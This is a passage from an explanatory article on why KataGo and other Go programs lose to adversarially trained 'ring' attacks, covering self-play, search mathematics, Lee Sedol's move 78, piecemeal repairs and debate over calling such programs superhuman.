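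Some errors did fade. Without search, the 20-block network lost every game to a program that placed random stones around the edge, while the 2022 network lost fewer than half. Wang and colleagues expect self-play to find the exploits that are easy to discover. The remaining errors are therefore those it has trouble finding or correcting.

### Too rare to affect a rating

Wu estimated that undecided large rings come up in less than 0.1% of games. Suppose the figure is 0.1% and the error turns half of those games from wins into losses. This costs the program 0.05% of all its results. If it would otherwise score 50% against an equal opponent, it now scores 49.95%, and the difference in rating is

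400 · log₁₀(0.5005 / 0.4995) ≈ 0.35

or about a third of a point.

Ordinary test matches can't detect a difference as small as 0.05 percentage points. The standard error of a win rate over n games is about 0.5/√n, so it takes four million games for that difference to equal two standard errors. KataGo had played only about 57 million games in its whole training up to June 2022. At that time, some newer 60-block networks might have been up to 150 points stronger than the one Wang and colleagues attacked, but those networks had played too few rated games to be sure.

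The real effect on ratings is probably smaller still. KataGo's networks get their ratings from games against each other, and if both players misjudge rings, neither gains much from the other's mistake.

Rarity also affects what the network learns. Wu describes two simple rules for counting a group's liberties. One counts each liberty once, and the other keeps a running count that goes wrong when the group forms a large ring. The rules agree in more than 99.9% of training games, so the data hardly favours the correct one. The network may then learn whichever rule is slightly easier.

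The repair of KataGo supports this explanation. After a few tenths of a percent of training games were started from ring positions, Wu saw the network's evaluation of many rings change dramatically within two months. At first these games made up only 0.08% of the total, close to Wu's upper limit for how often ring games arise naturally. If natural ring games were that common and taught the network as much, KataGo should have learned from them long before. Wu concluded that they must be much rarer. It is also possible that most of them teach the network little because nobody attacks the ring.

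But even a rate of 0.01% would have given KataGo more than 5,000 games with undecided rings by June 2022, and a person needs only a few examples. Rarity also can't explain why KataGo stayed vulnerable after Tseng and colleagues had it play 18% of its training games against ring attackers. The network learned to beat each attacker but still lost to the next. More examples help, but they don't seem to teach the network the general rule.

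### Both players make the same mistake

KataGo's value network learns to predict the results of KataGo's games against itself, which it plays imperfectly. Suppose the attacker can always capture a certain kind of ring, but misjudges it as safe and attacks in only one game out of 50. The ring then survives in 98% of the training games. A network that rates such rings as 98% safe is predicting self-play accurately, so training doesn't correct the estimate, even though it is badly wrong against an opponent who attacks every time.

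Ladders raise a similar problem. In a forum thread, MikeKyle wondered whether a program that can't read ladders would treat them as a coin toss, avoiding them when ahead and seeking them when behind. moha replied that this is a bad gamble against an opponent who may be able to read the ladder, so it can be better to keep a 30% or 40% chance of winning. In self-play, however, the opponent can't read ladders either, so the gamble may succeed about half the time, and training could reinforce it.

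In theory, some kinds of self-play should remove such errors. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. No opponent can exploit a player who follows a strategy from that pair.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why it matters which earlier versions a player trains against. If each new version learns only to beat the latest one, the player cycles endlessly from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. If each version instead learns the best reply to the average of all earlier versions, that average approaches one third of each move, which no opponent can exploit.

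Go has no hidden information or simultaneous moves, so a perfect player wouldn't need to choose moves at random. Such a player would score at least half against anybody, so players can form a rock-paper-scissors cycle only if they make mistakes. Cycles could therefore plausibly disappear as players improve. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that real-world games like Go become increasingly transitive at higher skill. In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C.

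The ring adversary breaks this pattern, since it beats KataGo but loses to novices. It doesn't quite refute Czarnecki and colleagues, though, because their claim is mainly about strong players. Ratings work well among KataGo's own networks, and the gaps between them stay about the same whether the networks search a little or a lot. But a player with a very high rating can still lose to one with a low rating.

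The adversary doesn't contradict the convergence theorem either. The theorem assumes that each new version finds the best reply to the earlier ones, and KataGo's training doesn't meet that condition. KataGo searches for that reply using the same network for both players, so if the network misjudges rings, the search can easily miss the reply that would expose the error.

Adversaries improve by learning to exploit one opponent's mistakes, and they often get worse against other opponents as a result. When Wang and colleagues retrained their ring adversary against the repaired network of May 2023, its win rate against the unrepaired 2022 network fell from 97% to 56%. Similarly, as the earlier adversary that exploited passing trained against the 2022 network, its win rate against the older 20-block network dropped to about 22%.

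Training against more varied opponents should help if self-play is the problem, but it doesn't guarantee a fix. The nine rounds of attack and defence gave KataGo a series of opponents that punished its mistakes, and that wasn't enough. In the 2019 post for Jane Street, Wu suspected that blind spots in Go come from two general problems: learned models are not robust, and training doesn't explore some strategies enough. Wu compared them to the failings that had kept AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, programs for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, from clearly superhuman play. AlphaStar had these failings even though it had trained in a league of different opponents.

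### Good moves that the search hardly examines

A program with a wrong value network could still find the right move by searching, but the search may take far too long to get there. The search formula, Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n), gives an idea of how long. (P is the move's prior, n its visits, and N the visits to all moves together.)

Let c be 1, and suppose a good move's Q is 0.5 below that of the favourite, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The favourite has nearly all the visits, so the second term of its formula is close to zero. The good move gets its next visit when

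N > (0.5 · (1 + n) / P)²

This gives the following totals:

| Prior of the good move | First visit | Second visit | Tenth visit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2,500 | 10,000 | 250,000 |
| 0.1% | 250,000 | 1 million | 25 million |
| 0.01% | 25 million | 100 million | 2.5 billion |

A prior ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many visits. KataGo usually values an untried move at only about 0.2 below the current position, so the first visit comes sooner. But the gap can easily reach 0.5 once the search has tried the move and the value network has badly underrated the result.

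The last column matters when the benefit of a move appears only much later. Each visit adds one position to the tree, so the search needs at least ten visits to reach the end of a ten-move sequence. If the value network is wrong about every position along the way, none of the earlier visits makes the move look better.

The problem is much worse if the same player has to find two unlikely moves. Suppose both have a prior of 1% and the same gap of 0.5. The search tries the second move only after 2,500 visits to the position where it becomes possible. The whole search needs about 16 billion visits before the first move collects that many. This may be why KataGo still chose losing moves in five ring positions after a billion visits, although the actual numbers depend on its priors there.

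Even a short trap can require a lot of search. Wang and colleagues examined six games in which KataGo's last chance to save a ring came only three moves before the capture. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found the right move in five of them. In the sixth, it failed with a million visits but succeeded with 2.5 million.

### Lee Sedol's move 78

Lee Sedol's win in the fourth game against AlphaGo is the best-known case of an unlikely move beating a program. Lee, playing White, was behind when he wedged a stone between two black ones at move 78. According to Google, the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo answered badly and lost.

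With a prior of 0.01%, the move would get its first visit after 25 million visits, according to the table above. This is only a rough guide because AlphaGo's search had different settings, but AlphaGo had probably examined the move very little before Lee played it.

The low prior doesn't explain AlphaGo's mistake, though. Once Lee's stone was on the board, AlphaGo no longer had to predict the move and could search the new position directly. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, said AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79 but did not detect it until move 87 (ZME Science, 2016).

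In the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Solomon argues that AlphaGo, playing Black, had a stronger reply to the wedge than the one it chose. Another member noted that AlphaGo spent about a minute on the reply, its usual time, and thought more time would hardly have helped because AlphaGo's evaluation didn't drop until eight moves later.

So a small prior explains why the move came as a surprise, but the loss seems to have come from wrong evaluations after it. The position was also hard for people. A professional following the game said he hadn't seen the stronger reply either, although one amateur in the thread said it was the first move he thought of. AlphaGo's error was therefore quite different from overlooking a doomed ring, which a weak player can often see.

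### Is the network's design to blame?

The programs that first showed the ring error all used convolutional networks and learned by AlphaZero's method, so researchers couldn't tell from their shared failure whether the design or the training was responsible. Tony Wang, writing for the research team, raised this question in the LessWrong discussion of the attack. Wu's double-counting theory pointed to convolution, while some researchers who study games between several learning programs considered it textbook knowledge that simple self-play leaves exploitable weaknesses.

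The later transformer had the same weakness, so the weakness doesn't require convolution. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, but they allow that the problem may lie in deep learning more generally, and that a much deeper transformer might avoid it.

Self-play doesn't seem to be necessary either. Ju and colleagues' two networks learned from human games, and both still lost some games that started from ready-made rings. These networks were weak, so some of the losses may have had other causes. But people rarely build large undecided rings, so human games, like self-play games, contain few examples of them. This makes rarity, combined with how neural networks generalise, a more likely common cause than convolution or self-play alone.

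A network's design still affects how easily it learns a rule, since transformer blocks made Ju and colleagues' network better at both ladders and rings.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that the two explanations could work together. A network that can't recognise rings in general might lose to rings in the top left corner and learn to avoid them there. If the attacker then moved to the top right, the network might learn to avoid rings there but forget how to avoid them in the top left. The cycle could continue around the four corners for ever.

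In Tseng and colleagues' later experiment, each new attacker found a different version of the ring, as the participant would have expected. But KataGo kept beating the earlier attackers, so forgetting didn't keep the cycle going in that experiment.

### Repairs for one error at a time

KataGo's developers and the researchers who attacked it have repaired many errors one by one. The repairs usually fixed the targeted error, but most left a related problem or covered only a narrow set of positions.

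| Error | Repair | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misread ladders | A hand-coded ladder reader supplies part of the input | More mistakes with failing ladders that are still worth starting |
| Miscounted liberties of large groups | Liberty counts in the input | No protection against the ring error |
| Passing too early | A rule against most passes | Losses in some seki positions |
| The Flying Dagger opening | A collection of variations added to the training | Other programs still play some variations badly |
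| Problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron* | A week of training on that problem | No general method for rare shapes |
| Misjudged rings | Ring positions added to the training | Errors on new kinds of ring |

The Flying Dagger shows why a strong program may need such help even in the opening. Some variations require an odd-looking move that may start with a low prior, and its benefit may not be clear until many moves later, so self-play can easily miss it.

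Wu's repair was to train KataGo on those variations, but a new network needs the same training. Tseng and colleagues' transformer had no such training, and its only loss to a professional was in a game with this opening.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simple program that plays mirror Go, reflecting each of KataGo's moves across one diagonal of the board. If KataGo plays on that diagonal, the program reflects the move across the other one. If the reflected point is occupied, it chooses the nearest legal move. Even with the rule against early passing, KataGo without search very occasionally lost to this program. With four or more visits, KataGo had little trouble.

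Deliberate copying must also be rare in self-play, but KataGo doesn't have to recognise it, because its ordinary good moves usually break the symmetry. Rarity therefore causes a lasting weakness only where the program's usual good moves fail. They fail in the ring positions because playing elsewhere normally makes sense when a group is safe.

The main limit of these repairs is that somebody has to know about the error first. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals and enthusiasts had studied with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness with rings before their adversary did. Wu had noticed that KataGo misjudged rings, but nobody knew that an opponent could produce them consistently. Hand-written code is also a poor option for rings because it would have to judge complicated fights, whereas a ladder has hardly any branches.

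It is also hard to tell how much safer a repair has made the program, because the compute needed to improve one attack is a poor guide to the compute needed to find another. After retraining their adversary against the May 2023 network, Wang and colleagues roughly extrapolated that it might need about 10,000 GPU-days to win 90% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then needed only 293 further GPU-days to win 75% against the May 2024 network, which had received much more ring training. The win rates differ, but most of the difference in GPU time probably comes from finding a better kind of ring.

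### Errors that don't fit a known kind

A list of known errors doesn't show how many others there are. One way to look for them is to estimate a program's exploitability, which is how much better the best possible opponent would do against it than against a perfect player. Nobody can calculate this exactly for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Training an adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better adversary might exist.

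Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind obtained such a lower bound by attacking a copy of AlphaZero. Their attacker won 65% of its games against the copy when it used 800 visits.

The strength of that copy is uncertain. Wang and colleagues estimated its rating by comparing it with weaker programs of known strength, and got 3174, 3419 or 3813 depending on which program and settings they started from. The top human had a rating of 3845. A separate comparison through AlphaGo put the copy slightly above Lee Sedol. These chains of comparisons also assume that Go is transitive, which is doubtful when the programs are so far apart in strength.

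The win rate doesn't show whether the attacker exploited a new error or used rings or early passes. Still, the result shows that KataGo isn't the only strong program with weaknesses that a specially trained opponent can exploit.

Lan and colleagues (2022) found errors in KataGo without training an opponent. They added two carefully chosen moves to a board. The added moves hardly changed KataGo's estimate of the winning chances with 800 visits, but they could make it play badly with fewer than 50. These errors don't depend on a ladder or a ring, so they are better evidence of mistakes outside the familiar kinds.

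Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves as input, and in these positions that history implies that KataGo has just chosen a poor move. An attacker who could choose KataGo's moves could win much more easily, for example by making it resign. The errors also appeared only with little search, so they aren't blind spots of the whole program. But they suggest that small changes can cause the network to make errors in many positions that nobody has categorized.

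### Should anyone call KataGo superhuman?

The LessWrong post about the ring attack originally described Go as "un-solved" in its title. Its author had often heard people call chess solved when they meant that computers were far better at it than humans. Readers objected that a game is solved only when its result with perfect play is known, which was never true of full-sized Go. The author then changed the title to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*.

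The author argued that KataGo isn't better than all people, because a strong amateur who has studied the ring attack can beat it. On this view, players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and only the result counts. This is still a strong claim about a program that beats every professional in ordinary games. The author proposed talking about Go more as people talk about StarCraft, where programs had not clearly surpassed the best humans.

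One reader compared the attack to querying a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a weakness, and doubted that someone who used that weakness would really have beaten Carlsen. The author replied that it depends on how much the person has to understand. Winning wouldn't count if two silly opening moves somehow made Carlsen play at random, but probably only another top grandmaster could exploit a real pattern in his play.

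The ring attack falls between these two cases. It takes a strong amateur to carry out, but a much weaker player could have avoided the mistake it exploits. This is why the comparison with Carlsen is so unfavourable to KataGo. Whatever weaknesses a human champion may have, one wouldn't expect them to keep ignoring a large group in obvious danger.

The evidence of superhuman strength comes mostly from games against opponents who were trying to play well. ELF OpenGo, for example, won all 20 of its games against professionals. Even that record is statistically compatible with a true win rate of only 83%, and it is little evidence of how the program would do against opponents who know a specific weakness. Games on public servers test this slightly better, because people can play the same program many times and learn its habits, but hardly any of them would have found the ring attack by chance.

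In 2019, Wu had already described Go programs as "superhuman on average" in the Jane Street post. That is more accurate than calling them superhuman without qualification or saying they are not superhuman.
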